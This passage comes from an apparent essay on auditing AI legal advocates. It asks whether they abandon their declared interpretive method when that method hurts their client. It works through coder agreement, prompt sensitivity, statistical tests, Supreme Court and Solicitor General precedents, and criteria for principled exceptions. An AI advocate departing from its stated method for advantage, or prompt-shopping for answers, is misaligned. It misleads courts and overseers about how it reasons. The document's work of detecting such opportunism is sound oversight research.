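The political scientists Robert Howard and Jeffrey Segal have coded lawyers' briefs by type of argument, but most evidence on how reliably people code legal arguments comes from judges' opinions. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023), four senior law students labeled paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions as "formal" for mechanical rule-following, "grand" for reasoning that weighs social and practical consequences, or "none". After weeks of training they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, on a scale where 1 means coders always agree and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. Agreement improved after the team added a decision chart that split each choice into simpler questions.

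Language models did badly at the time. Thalken and colleagues measured them by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over the three labels, GPT-4 scored between 0.22 and 0.45, depending on the prompt. A much smaller model they trained on the students' labels scored 0.70.

Koref and colleagues used finer categories that are closer to the sources in a declaration. At least two trained coders read each of 272 decisions, and the team measured their agreement in two successive parts of the work:

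| Type of argument | Alpha, first part | Alpha, second part |
|---|---|---|
| Case law | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Legal scholarship | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| History of the law | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Principles and values | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Purpose | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Wording | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Place in the legal system | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Practical consequences | 0.20 | 0.21 |

By the usual convention, an agreement score of 0.8 is good and anything below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Precedent is easy to recognise, presumably because courts cite it by name. Wording and purpose, the two categories that matter most in the charter cases, fall short. More examples and flowcharts helped only a little with the worst categories. The team found most disagreements reasonable and attributed them more to the concepts than to the coders or the instructions. A senior colleague settled each dispute, which produces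 a usable record but doesn't make the categories clearer.

Newer models do better than GPT-4 did. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) tested four of them on decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court. Their average F1 scores over seven tasks ranged from 0.70 to 0.79. The models were best at identifying arguments from wording, with an average F1 of 0.83, and worst at identifying arguments from the structure of the law, at 0.58. Arguments from purpose scored 0.71. These scores measure agreement with a single annotator, so they don't show that models code wording more reliably than the Czech students did. Ringe also left out the strongest closed models, which may do better.

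Models tended to mislabel a sentence as an argument from wording because it contained the word "wording", and they missed arguments from purpose that built up over several sentences. An advocate could exploit both errors, so they matter to an auditor. The right label can also depend on what the sentence supports. In one German decision, the court was interpreting section 37 of the electoral law when it quoted the word "redetermination" from section 46. The quotation looks like an argument from wording, but the court was arguing from how the two sections fit together. Human and machine coders therefore need to see the reading that each passage supports.

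Coding an argument against its declared method may be easier than coding it by school of thought, because the declaration gives the coder a closed list of sources and the coder can check whether the argument uses any others. The auditor should still have two people code a sample independently, report how often they agreed, and keep every original label. A language model can code the rest if its labels match theirs well enough on the sample.

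Coding errors unrelated to the client tend to make opportunism look smaller than it is. Suppose an advocate departs from its declared method in 40% of its arguments when the method hurts its client and 10% when it helps, and coders misjudge 20% of arguments, whether or not the advocate departed. They will record 44% and 26%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 18. Errors that depend on the client's interest are worse because they can create a gap where none exists, which is the main reason to hide the client's identity from coders.

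### Why each case needs several runs

An advocate's argument may also change because of chance or the wording of its instructions. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lee and Egbert asked ChatGPT 100 times whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. Sixty-eight answers were yes, 18 were that it could be but not in the traditional sense, and 14 were that it depended on some condition. In Waldon and colleagues' own test, a small model's answer to the same question reversed when they added "If not, what would you call it?" They ran each version only once, so chance may have played a part.

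Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested wording on a larger scale. They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways, for instance by reversing "yes or no" or by asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, at least one wording changed the answer.

That figure makes the problem look worse than it is for a current advocate. Some of the questions contained double negatives that confuse people too, and many of the models were small or had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4, the strongest of them, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which an interested party rewords a question until it gets the answer it wants. The sample declaration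 is open to this because it involves asking five models whether the text is clear. The court should settle on several wordings of that question before either side knows which ones help it.

Those experiments asked models for a reading, whereas an advocate starts with its conclusion and varies the argument for it. The auditor still has to separate accidental variation from opportunism. Suppose an advocate argues from purpose in 30% of its runs, regardless of which side that helps. If the auditor runs each version of the harbour case once, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the advocate argues from purpose in the original and from text in the reversed version, just as an opportunist would. The opposite switch, which hurts the administrator, is equally likely. Over 20 runs of each version, this advocate should argue from purpose about six times in each. An opportunist might do so 18 times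 in the original and once in the reversed version.

Repeating an identical prompt reveals only part of the accidental variation. When Fluri and colleagues asked a forecasting question four times in identical wording, chance accounted for less than 20% of the serious inconsistencies they had found between paraphrases. The 20 runs could therefore be split into four runs of each of five wordings, using the same wordings for both versions of the case.

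For cases from the docket, the auditor can reopen the conversation that the clerk saved before each submission and let the advocate argue again, but it has to use the same version of the model. *Generative Misinterpretation* reports that one OpenAI model favoured the second filing in the prenuptial case by more than 100 to 1, while a later version favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. If the operator upgrades the advocate between two disputes, the upgrade alone could explain a change of method. OpenAI had already withdrawn the older model when the article appeared, so an operator that expects an audit should make sure it can still run the old version.

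## Testing whether departures follow the advocate's interest

After coding, the auditor knows which side the declared method favoured in each dispute and whether the advocate departed from the method. To test for selective departure, the auditor compares the departure rate in disputes where the method favoured the advocate's side with the rate in disputes where it favoured the other side. The two rates should be similar if the advocate departs only by accident.

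### Spaeth's test

Justice Felix Frankfurter of the US Supreme Court had a reputation for judicial restraint, meaning that he deferred to legislatures and government agencies. In 1964 the political scientist Harold Spaeth compared this reputation with Frankfurter's votes on rulings by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between employers and unions. *An Original Look at Originalism* (Howard and Segal, 2002) reports that over seven terms Frankfurter voted to uphold 60% of the board's decisions overall, but 88% of its anti-union decisions and only 29% of its pro-union ones. A judge practising restraint should defer to the board whichever side it favours, so Spaeth concluded that the votes reflected economic conservatism.

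The conclusion assumes that the two groups of decisions were equally sound in law. If the board's pro-union rulings had weaker legal support, a neutral judge would also have overturned more of them. The result may also be specific to labour cases. *Was There Ever Such a Thing as Judicial Self-Restraint?* (Epstein and Landes, 2012) applied the same split to 647 cases in which the Court reviewed a federal law. Frankfurter voted to strike down 27% of 89 conservative laws and 18% of 107 liberal ones. The gap is small, not statistically significant, and in the opposite direction from the one Spaeth's verdict would suggest.

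But it doesn't fully clear Frankfurter. The 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, runs from about −3 to 21 points. An advocate could likewise pass an audit on one charter provision and fail on another, so the auditor should report which disputes the result covers.

Epstein and Landes also describe "opportunistic" restraintists, who seem restrained only because they liked most of the laws they reviewed. Justice Frank Murphy voted to strike down 23% of the laws he reviewed, but he voted against 63% of the conservative laws and 11% of the liberal ones. Only 19 of his 84 cases involved conservative laws. An advocate can build an equally misleading record of following its declared method if that method nearly always helps its client.

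### Howard and Segal's audit

Howard and Segal turned Spaeth's split into a test of whether Justices follow arguments about the text of a law and the intent of its makers. They read the lawyers' briefs rather than the Justices' opinions, because a Justice can cite the text only when it helps. They assumed that a party with a plausible textual argument would make it, so the briefs gave them a measure of what the text supported, independent of the Justices' votes. In an audit of AI advocates, the declaration and the coder who applies it to neutral facts provide the same kind of independent measure.

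The study covered 895 cases from eight terms between 1979 and 1994. Howard and Segal counted a brief as making a textual claim if it cited, for example, the "plain meaning" or "the language of the statute" in support of its side. References to legislative history or the framers' intent counted as claims about intent. Appeals to policy or precedent counted as neither, nor did bare assertions that Congress must have intended the result. They also recorded whether the other side disputed the claim or made one of its own. For the simplest test, they kept only the cases in which just one side made a textual claim, about 255 in all. An auditor can expect to lose a similar share of cases, because many disputes won't depend on the declared method.

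They then compared how often each Justice supported the side making the textual claim:

| Justice | When the conservative side claimed the text | When the liberal side claimed the text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehnquist | 73.0% of 122 | 28.7% of 129 | 44.3 points |
| Scalia | 54.2% of 48 | 45.3% of 64 | 8.9 points |
| Stewart | 66.0% of 53 | 51.0% of 49 | 15.0 points |
| White | 60.0% of 110 | 53.3% of 107 | 6.7 points |
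| Kennedy | 54.3% of 35 | 53.2% of 47 | 1.1 points |

To pass, a Justice had to support textual claims from both sides more than half the time. Of the 16 Justices, only Kennedy, Stewart and White did so. None passed the same test for claims about intent.

An auditor should measure selectivity by the gap itself rather than by this pass mark. Stewart passed despite a gap of 15 points because his lower figure was just above 50%, while Scalia failed with a gap of about nine points because his was just below. Howard and Segal's table marks Scalia's gap as statistically significant, but the usual formula gives a confidence interval from about −10 to 28 points, so his result is much less clear than Rehnquist's.

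The comparison also needs a baseline, which is how often a Justice supports the same kind of party when it makes no textual claim. Scalia and Thomas supported liberal parties less than half the time when those parties made textual claims, but more often than when they didn't. So the text may have influenced them somewhat, even though they failed the test. Howard and Segal noticed this only after seeing the data, and say that confirming it would take a new sample. Once they controlled for which side the petitioner was on, arguments from text or intent had no significant effect on any Justice's votes.

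For an AI advocate, the baseline can be a second instance that argues the other side of the same files under the same declaration. If interest drives the departures, the second instance will depart from the method mostly in the disputes where the first one kept to it. If both instances depart in the same disputes, the cause is probably something about those disputes, such as a confusing text.

Howard and Segal admit several limits. They recorded whether a brief made an argument but couldn't tell how central it was. They assumed that petitioners' and respondents' claims were equally good on average. One of them, a lawyer, did the primary coding. About a quarter of the cases contained ambiguous language, and they discussed these and usually recorded no claim. Their study also tests which arguments judges accept, rather than which ones an advocate makes, as the audit does. It is therefore useful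 mainly as a design, which an audit of AI advocates can improve with a second coder and a method declared in advance.

### Eighty charter disputes

Suppose two AI advocates have each argued 80 disputes under the charter. For each advocate, the declared method favours the advocate's side in 40 disputes and the other side in 40.

| | Departures when the method helps | Departures when the method hurts | All departures | Gap |
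|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate A | 2 of 40 (5%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 40 points |
| Advocate B | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 0 points |

Both advocates comply 75% of the time, so they would get the same compliance score. But A follows its method when doing so doesn't hurt its client, and abandons it in nearly half of the disputes where following it would. B's departures don't follow its client's interest, though whoever runs the proceeding may still want to replace it for carelessness.

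Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to calculate the uncertainty of such a gap. If p₁ and p₂ are the departure rates in groups of n₁ and n₂ independent disputes, the standard error of the gap is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

For A, the standard error is √[(0.05 × 0.95)/40 + (0.45 × 0.55)/40], or about 0.086. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 40 ± 17, or about 23 to 57 points, so the data are hard to reconcile with an advocate that departs equally often in both groups. B's interval runs from −19 to 19 points, so its equal rates are consistent with anything from no selectivity to a fair amount.

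Another way to test A is to assume that the client's interest makes no difference, so that A's 20 departures fall at random among the 80 disputes. The p-value, the probability under this assumption of a split at least as uneven as 2 and 18 in either direction, is about 0.00005.

### Why ten disputes a side are too few

An advocate that departs from its method in 1 of 10 disputes where the method helps and 5 of 10 where it hurts has the same 40-point gap as A. Six departures can be distributed over 20 disputes in 38,760 ways, and 2,730 of these (7%) put at most one departure among the disputes where the method helps. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this, so p is about 0.14, meaning that an even-handed advocate with six departures would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven.

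The standard formula hides this problem. Its interval for the small audit, 4 to 76 points, excludes zero and so seems to show that the advocate's departures follow its interest. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using such formulas with fewer than a few hundred cases. In their simulations of a single success rate, intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases. If an advocate never departs in a group, the formula also assigns no uncertainty to that rate of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions and avoids this mistake. An interval built from Wilson limits barely changes A's result (22 to 56 points), but in the small audit it runs from just below zero to 68.

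In the Supreme Court data, for example, Justices Rehnquist and Alito each had a gap of about 30 points between the shares of liberal and conservative laws they voted to strike down. Epstein and Landes had 303 votes from Rehnquist, and his gap was clearly significant, but they had only 29 from Alito, whose gap was not significant at the usual 5% level.

The auditor should work out the necessary number of disputes before the audit. Adapting Miller's formula to two separate groups, each group needs about

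n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For advocates that depart in a quarter of all disputes, as A and B do, the results are:

| Departure rate when the method helps | Departure rate when it hurts | Gap | Disputes needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
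| 5% | 45% | 40 points | 15 |
| 15% | 35% | 20 points | 70 |
| 20% | 30% | 10 points | 291 |

The first figure is optimistic because the formula works poorly for such small groups. With 40 disputes in each group, the audit would detect a true gap of 20 points only about half the time. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many disputes, so an operator who wants to rule out mild favouritism needs hundreds of them.

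Reversed pairs can reduce this number. Some questions lead the advocate to depart whichever side it is on, and comparing the two versions of each pair removes that shared effect. By Miller's formula for paired data, if departures in the two versions have a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, pairing halves the variance of the gap, the same reduction as doubling the number of pairs.

### When the disputes are related

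These calculations treat every dispute as a separate piece of evidence. If one order leads to ten lawsuits and the advocate reuses its brief, the auditor counts one argument ten times.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a language model's score on a mathematics test varies when problems share templates. Across samples of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score about half the time.

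The standard correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases from each source and ρ is how similar the results from one source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose each of A's two groups of 40 disputes came from four orders, ten from each. If ρ were about 0.74, as it was for the mathematics templates, the design effect would be 7.7. Each group of 40 disputes would then give about as much information as five independent ones, and A's interval would widen to between −7 and 87 points. If ρ were only about 0.04, as it was on a programming test where the problems came from shared software projects, the interval would be 21 to 59 points, almost as narrow as before the correction.

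Nobody seems to have measured ρ for an AI advocate's departures, and the verdict on A could depend on it. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results, because a sample from very few sources contains too little information about how much sources differ. An auditor with no earlier results should take one dispute from each order, or at least use as many orders as possible. If the same order appears in both groups, its peculiarities partly cancel out when the auditor compares the two groups.

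Repeated runs of one dispute are related too. Running four disputes 20 times each produces 80 transcripts but only four disputes. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each question and treating the average as one observation. Extra runs reduce the noise within a question but not the differences between questions. In Miller's example, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds.

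### Testing more than once

An auditor who checks the results after every dispute and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 will eventually flag every advocate, even one whose departures don't follow its interest. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a test which continuously checks an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of disputes in advance and test once.

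*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind of test, which allows continuous monitoring. It compares an AI system's treatment of two groups of people, and it adapts easily to two groups of disputes. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the advocate departs from its declared method more often when the method hurts it. Each round pairs a dispute where the method hurts the advocate with one where it helps. If the auditor stakes half the money, a departure only in the first dispute multiplies the money by 1.5, a departure only in the second multiplies it by 0.5, and any other result leaves it unchanged.

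If the advocate departs equally often in both groups, gains and losses are equally likely, so the auditor can't expect to make money. The chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often the auditor checks the results. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the target is 20. Eight winning rounds without a loss bring the total to 25.6 and end the audit. An advocate with A's departure rates would typically reach the target after about 20 rounds, or 40 disputes, while the money bet against B would tend to shrink. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake as results arrive, which detects selectivity faster when the auditor doesn't know how large the gap is. Related disputes are still a problem because the first lawsuit over an order helps predict the next. Each order should therefore count only once.

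Zhou and colleagues extend this approach to auditors who choose each new case based on earlier results. Such audits often use only 10 to 50 cases, and in their experiments some produced a sound conclusion after 20. An auditor could then concentrate on provisions where the advocate seems weakest, but could not estimate the advocate's average departure rate this way.

Auditing many advocates also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 even-handed advocates each face a test with a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one fails is 64%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, describes two corrections. Holm's method compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Advocate A would still fail, since its p-value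 is far below 0.0025, but an advocate with a p-value of 0.02 would probably pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the advocates it flags. It suits a first screening, after which people read the transcripts.

When Chandrahas applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to a published ranking of nine language models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer statistically significant. The correction covered all 36 possible comparisons, including those nobody would have reported. Likewise, an auditor who tests one advocate on ten provisions and reports only the worst result should correct for all ten comparisons.

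### What coding errors do to the gap

Random coding errors shrink the measured gap. If coders misjudge a share e of arguments in both groups, the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the true gap. With 20% errors, A's gap falls from 40 points to 24, with an interval from about 4 to 44, so A would still fail, but an advocate with a smaller gap might pass. If the auditor learns the error rate from a second round of coding, they can divide the measured gap by (1 − 2e) to estimate the true gap, though this widens the interval by the same factor.

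Coders can also misjudge which side the method favours, which puts disputes in the wrong group. If a tenth of the disputes in each of A's groups belonged in the other, A's measured rates would be 9% and 41%, and the gap would shrink to 32 points. Neither kind of random error makes an even-handed advocate look selective.

Errors that differ between the groups can create a false gap, and adding more disputes will only make the auditor more confident in it. The second round of coding should therefore measure errors separately in each group.

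Coders also need a rule for borderline arguments. Howard and Segal usually treated ambiguous briefs as making no claim, which was cautious but may have missed real claims. It is more informative to calculate the gap twice, once counting every disputed argument as a departure and once counting none. If coders disagreed about five of A's 18 departures where the method hurt, leaving them out would reduce its gap to 27.5 points. The interval would still be about 12 to 44, so the verdict on A wouldn't depend on those five.

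### Setting the threshold in advance

An auditor who picks the threshold after seeing the results can pass or fail almost any advocate. The operator, the auditor and ideally the other side should therefore agree beforehand on how large a gap to tolerate, which error rates to accept, how many disputes to examine, and how to treat related disputes and ambiguous arguments.

Zero is a poor choice for the tolerated gap because, with thousands of disputes, even a two-point gap that may matter to nobody becomes statistically significant. Chugg and colleagues' test can allow for a gap up to a chosen size. Suppose the parties tolerate 10 points. The auditor flags an advocate only if its whole interval lies above 10, clears it only if the whole interval lies below 10, and otherwise reports that the evidence is insufficient. The auditor flags A because its interval starts at 22 or 23, and does not clear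 B because its interval reaches 19. Even if B's rates stayed equal, the audit would need about 145 disputes in each group to clear it.

The tolerance makes mild opportunism harder to prove. If an advocate's true gap is 20 points, showing that it exceeds a tolerance of 10 points takes about 280 disputes in each group, while showing that it exceeds zero takes 70. Most of the added work is coding the extra disputes.

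The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how common opportunism is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 advocates are selective, and the audit catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag 80 advocates correctly and 45 wrongly, so more than a third of its flags will be false. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% reduces the wrong flags to nine, about a tenth of the total, but requires roughly 50% more disputes. The 5% rate is good enough if a flag only leads someone to read the transcripts and ask whether the departures had good reasons. If a flag removes the advocate from the proceeding, the 1% rate is worth the extra work.

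## Judging whether a departure was principled, and what should follow

After an auditor flags an advocate, someone has to read the transcripts and decide whether the departures had good reasons. The overall record can't settle this, because some departures in a lopsided record may be justified, and the only departure in an otherwise clean one may be opportunistic. US judges and government lawyers have long accused one another of changing their methods to suit the result, and their disputes suggest questions for the reviewer to ask.

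### A quarrel over tariffs

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gave President Trump no power to impose tariffs. The act allows a president who has declared an emergency to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Trump had used it to put duties of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

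Three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. It requires executive officials who claim a sweeping power to point to clear authorization from Congress, not just vague or general words that could literally cover the power. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution separates lawmaking from execution, and that Congress is unlikely to give away a hugely consequential power in ambiguous language. He noted that no president had used the act for tariffs in its half century. When Congress delegates tariff power, it uses words such as "duty" and sets limits, for example a maximum of 15% for 150 days.

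The Court had applied the same reasoning in four cases between 2021 and 2023, while Joe Biden was president. It blocked a nationwide limit on evictions, a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, a reading of environmental law that would have let regulators force a move away from coal, and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. The votes in those cases and the tariff case look awkward for several justices:

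| Justices | Four cases under Biden | Tariffs under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Against the executive | Against the executive |
| Kagan, Sotomayor | For the executive | Against the executive |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Against the executive | For the executive |

Justice Jackson, who joined the Court in 2022, took part only in the student-loan case and the tariff case, and voted as Kagan did.

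Gorsuch wrote a separate concurrence criticising every colleague except Roberts. He accuses Kagan's group of inconsistency. In the earlier cases they read broad statutes to their full extent, accepting, for instance, that a power to "waive or modify" student-loan rules covered cancelling the loans. He argues that they now read the equally broad emergency act narrowly. He also thinks that the contextual clues they rely on, such as the lack of any earlier tariff under the act, are the major questions doctrine under another name.

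Kagan replies that the doctrine is unnecessary because ordinary interpretation gives the same result, and that this case is "nearly the opposite" of the earlier ones. In her view, the statutes in those cases granted the claimed power and this one does not. Roberts gives the details in the part of his opinion that her group joined. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but not tax it. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. Kagan's reply is good on the wording but weaker on context, because the earlier cases also involved new and very large claims of power, and the same justices sided with the government in those cases.

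Barrett voted the same way throughout, so Gorsuch objects only to her explanation. She sees the doctrine as common sense about how people communicate. In the student-loan case, she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. Few people would take that as permission for an overnight trip to an amusement park. Gorsuch answers that this intuition depends on shared norms about babysitters, and that Barrett's version of the doctrine sometimes requires clear words and sometimes requires nothing special. She replies that he "takes down a straw man", and that she would never give up the most natural reading of a statute. Still, if a method's strictness varies from case to case, an auditor can't test whether someone follows it, even if their votes are consistent.

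The three dissenters are in a harder position because they accept the doctrine, agree that the tariffs are important enough to trigger it, and still side with the president. Kavanaugh replies for them that the act is clear enough. President Nixon imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and his lawyers defended it under an earlier law with the same wording. He adds that foreign trade is within a president's expertise and that the power to regulate imports is central to the act. Gorsuch accepts the point about expertise but accuses the dissent of "grade inflation" on the rest. Nixon's tariff was the only earlier one anybody had defended under either law, and the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

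Kavanaugh argues, as a fallback, that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Gorsuch would relax it only where the Constitution gives the president some power of his own. The government had conceded that peacetime tariffs belong to Congress alone, so his exception would not cover them. Gorsuch also asks how Kavanaugh's exception fits the earlier cases, since climate change and the pandemic were global problems too. Kavanaugh responds that Gorsuch's narrower exception would be "jurisprudentially chaotic".

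Thomas adds his own theory that Congress may hand over most of its powers completely, except the power to make rules for taking away life, liberty or property. He considers importing goods a privilege, so he sees no constitutional problem with delegating tariffs. Gorsuch points out that student loan forgiveness is presumably a privilege too, yet Thomas joined the decision that applied the doctrine to it.

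Counting votes can't settle these charges. The comparison has only one Trump case, whereas the audit of 80 charter disputes compared 40 with 40, and the tariff statute differs from the others in ways that might matter to an honest reader. The appointing president's party doesn't fully explain the votes either. Reason's *Gorsuch Blasts Thomas, Alito, and Kavanaugh for Favoring Trump's Illegal Tariffs* (2026) notes that the six Republican appointees split three to three.

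The justices also mean different things by the doctrine. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, most of them, but not the dissenters, require more than an important question to trigger it. Gorsuch's record of his colleagues' positions was also incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *An MQD Receipt Justice Gorsuch Overlooked* (2026) reports that Kagan and Sotomayor had joined at least one opinion that expressly relied on the doctrine, so their past positions were less uniform than his account suggests.

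### When government lawyers change position

The US Solicitor General's office provides many more examples. Lemos and Widiss count a reversal when the Solicitor General asks the Supreme Court to read a legal rule differently from how government lawyers read it in earlier litigation. Those lawyers may have taken the earlier position in the same case or another one, and in the Supreme Court or a lower federal court. A change of policy alone doesn't count. If an agency replaces policy A with policy B and maintains that the law allows both, its reading of the law hasn't changed. It has reversed itself only if it now argues that the law forbids A.

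Their 131 cases fall into four types:

| Where the government took its earlier position | Cases | Share | Government's side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, same case | 13 | 10% | 31% |
| Supreme Court, different case | 26 | 20% | 58% |
| Lower court, same case | 49 | 37% | 65% |
| Lower court, different case | 43 | 33% | 63% |
| All | 131 | 100% | 59% |

The most publicised kind of reversal, in which the office contradicts what it previously told the Supreme Court, makes up only 30% of the total. Lemos and Widiss caution against reading much into the 31% success rate for switching within a case, which may look like a penalty. There were only 13 such cases, and five came from the change from Trump to Biden, when a Democratic administration faced a conservative Court. Overall, the government won 59% of the time, close to the 60% to 70% that other studies report for the office in general.

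The list is also incomplete. Lemos and Widiss found cases by searching briefs, transcripts and opinions for phrases such as "upon further reflection", so they would have missed a reversal that nobody mentioned. An auditor with full logs of an AI advocate's arguments can check for reversals that nobody has pointed out.

They describe four often overlapping reasons for reversals. One is that a new administration may read the law differently. Another is that the government may have two roles that conflict. As an employer, the Postal Service had argued that it could reserve lighter work for people injured on the job. In *Young v. United Parcel Service* (2015), the government supported a pregnant delivery worker who was challenging a similar policy. Justice Ginsburg reminded the Solicitor General that government lawyers had once called the worker's argument "frivolous".

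Circumstances can change too. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission opposed forcing certain investors' claims into arbitration. It later dropped its opposition, partly because Congress had given it the power to ensure that arbitration procedures were adequate.

The remaining reason is ordinary advocacy. In a 1991 case, the government needed to show that its reading of one statute did not make a second statute, on medical malpractice, redundant, so it read the second statute broadly. In *Levin v. United States* (2013), where the second statute was itself in dispute, the government read it more narrowly. Both times it was defending military doctors and itself against lawsuits. The government did the same in *Barton v. Barr*, one of the cases in which Yeatman and Dynar accused the Justice Department of hiding its reliance on deference. The government changed its account of one clause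 in an immigration rule, but wanted the rule to apply broadly both times.

Anyone auditing for selective departure should worry most about cases like *Levin* and *Barton*, where the government changed its argument but stayed on the same side, as the administrator's advocate does in the charter cases. When a new administration reverses a position, the government often changes sides as well. Two examples don't establish a pattern, and Lemos and Widiss were not looking for one, but their list would be a good place to search for one.

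### Should inconsistency cost an advocate trust?

Lemos and Widiss argue that a change of position should not by itself make an advocate less credible. If people have relied on the old position, a court can consider the harm to them directly. If the worry is carelessness, the change may show that one of the two readings was wrong, but it is no reason to prefer the older one. The government has had longer to think about the newer reading, which may also reflect what it has learned from running its programmes. They think reversals after an election are among the easiest to defend, because voters chose the new administration. Opportunism is harder to excuse, and they concede that some of their cases fit poorly with the ideal of a Solicitor General who puts justice before winning.

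Judges and former Solicitors General have tended to take the opposite view. In *Stare Decisis in the Office of the Solicitor General* (2021), Dreeben recounts a 2018 discussion between two former Solicitors General, Elena Kagan and Paul Clement. Kagan, who served under Obama before becoming a justice, said the office's credibility depends largely on courts believing that it serves the country's long-term interests, so the bar for changing position should be high. Clement, who served under George W. Bush, also started from a presumption against change.

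The best argument for their view is that judges can't check everything an advocate tells them. If an advocate has kept to a reading even when it weakened the advocate's own case, a judge has some reason to believe its next assurance. But keeping to a position can also hurt other people. In 2009, the Obama administration inherited a brief arguing that a convicted man had no constitutional right to the physical evidence for a DNA test. The state conceded that the test could exonerate him, but the new administration kept its predecessor's position, and the Supreme Court agreed with it.

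Judges also penalise inconsistency unevenly. They rebuked the Obama administration's lawyers for several reversals. But in the first Trump administration's first full term before the Supreme Court, the Solicitor General's office reversed its position in four major cases, heard little complaint and won all four.

Dreeben, who worked in the office under 14 confirmed or acting Solicitors General, takes a middle position. If the office concludes that its earlier reading was wrong, he thinks it should normally give the Court its current one. A brief isn't binding law, and the judges benefit from hearing what the government now believes. But the office should first consult the agencies and its career lawyers, keep the old position if the arguments are evenly balanced, and openly acknowledge any change. It may also keep a position it doubts for special reasons, such as criminal convictions that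 depend on it.

Openness about the reason also matters. In a 2012 hearing about employee benefits, the government's lawyers attributed a change to "further reflection" by the Secretary of Labor. Roberts told them that changing position was "perfectly fine" but that they should have admitted the real reason was a new Secretary.

The argument from elections doesn't help an AI advocate, since nobody votes for it. If voters replace the administrator, the new administrator can record a new declaration for later disputes. Dreeben's conditions are more useful. An advocate that departs from its method should say so, explain why, and have reached the decision by some process other than searching for a winning argument. But an advocate instructed to win can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, so somebody has to test the explanation.

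### Three tests for an exception

A principled exception should pass three tests:

1. The advocate declared it beforehand, or can state it as a general rule that mentions neither its client nor the particular case.
2. The advocate would apply the exception if the sides were reversed.
3. The advocate accepts the exception in later cases, including those where it hurts.

Kavanaugh's exception for foreign affairs does fairly well on the first test. He stated it in general terms and had begun to set it out in another case in June 2025, after Trump announced the tariffs but before the Court heard the challenge. Gorsuch's question about climate change is a version of the second test, because he was asking whether the dissenters would give a Democratic president the same freedom. Kagan's equivalent is whether she would stop a Democratic president who treated a power to regulate as a power to tax.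 Only later cases can settle the third test for Kavanaugh or Kagan. Earlier cases can also provide evidence, as with Thomas and the student loans, although a judge may sincerely adopt a new theory.

An undeclared exception remains a departure even if it passes the tests. The advocate should face no penalty for it, but the auditor should keep it in the record and report the results with and without such cases. Otherwise a sympathetic auditor could explain away an entire pattern one case at a time.

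Suppose the administrator's advocate is bound by the sample textualist declaration and offers four excuses for unpublished orders:

| Reason for upholding the order | General rule? | Accepted when it hurts the administrator? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood had closed every place of publication. | Yes, and declared beforehand | Yes | No departure, if the advocate proves the flood |
| Waiting for publication would have cost lives. | Yes, but undeclared | Yes | Principled departure |
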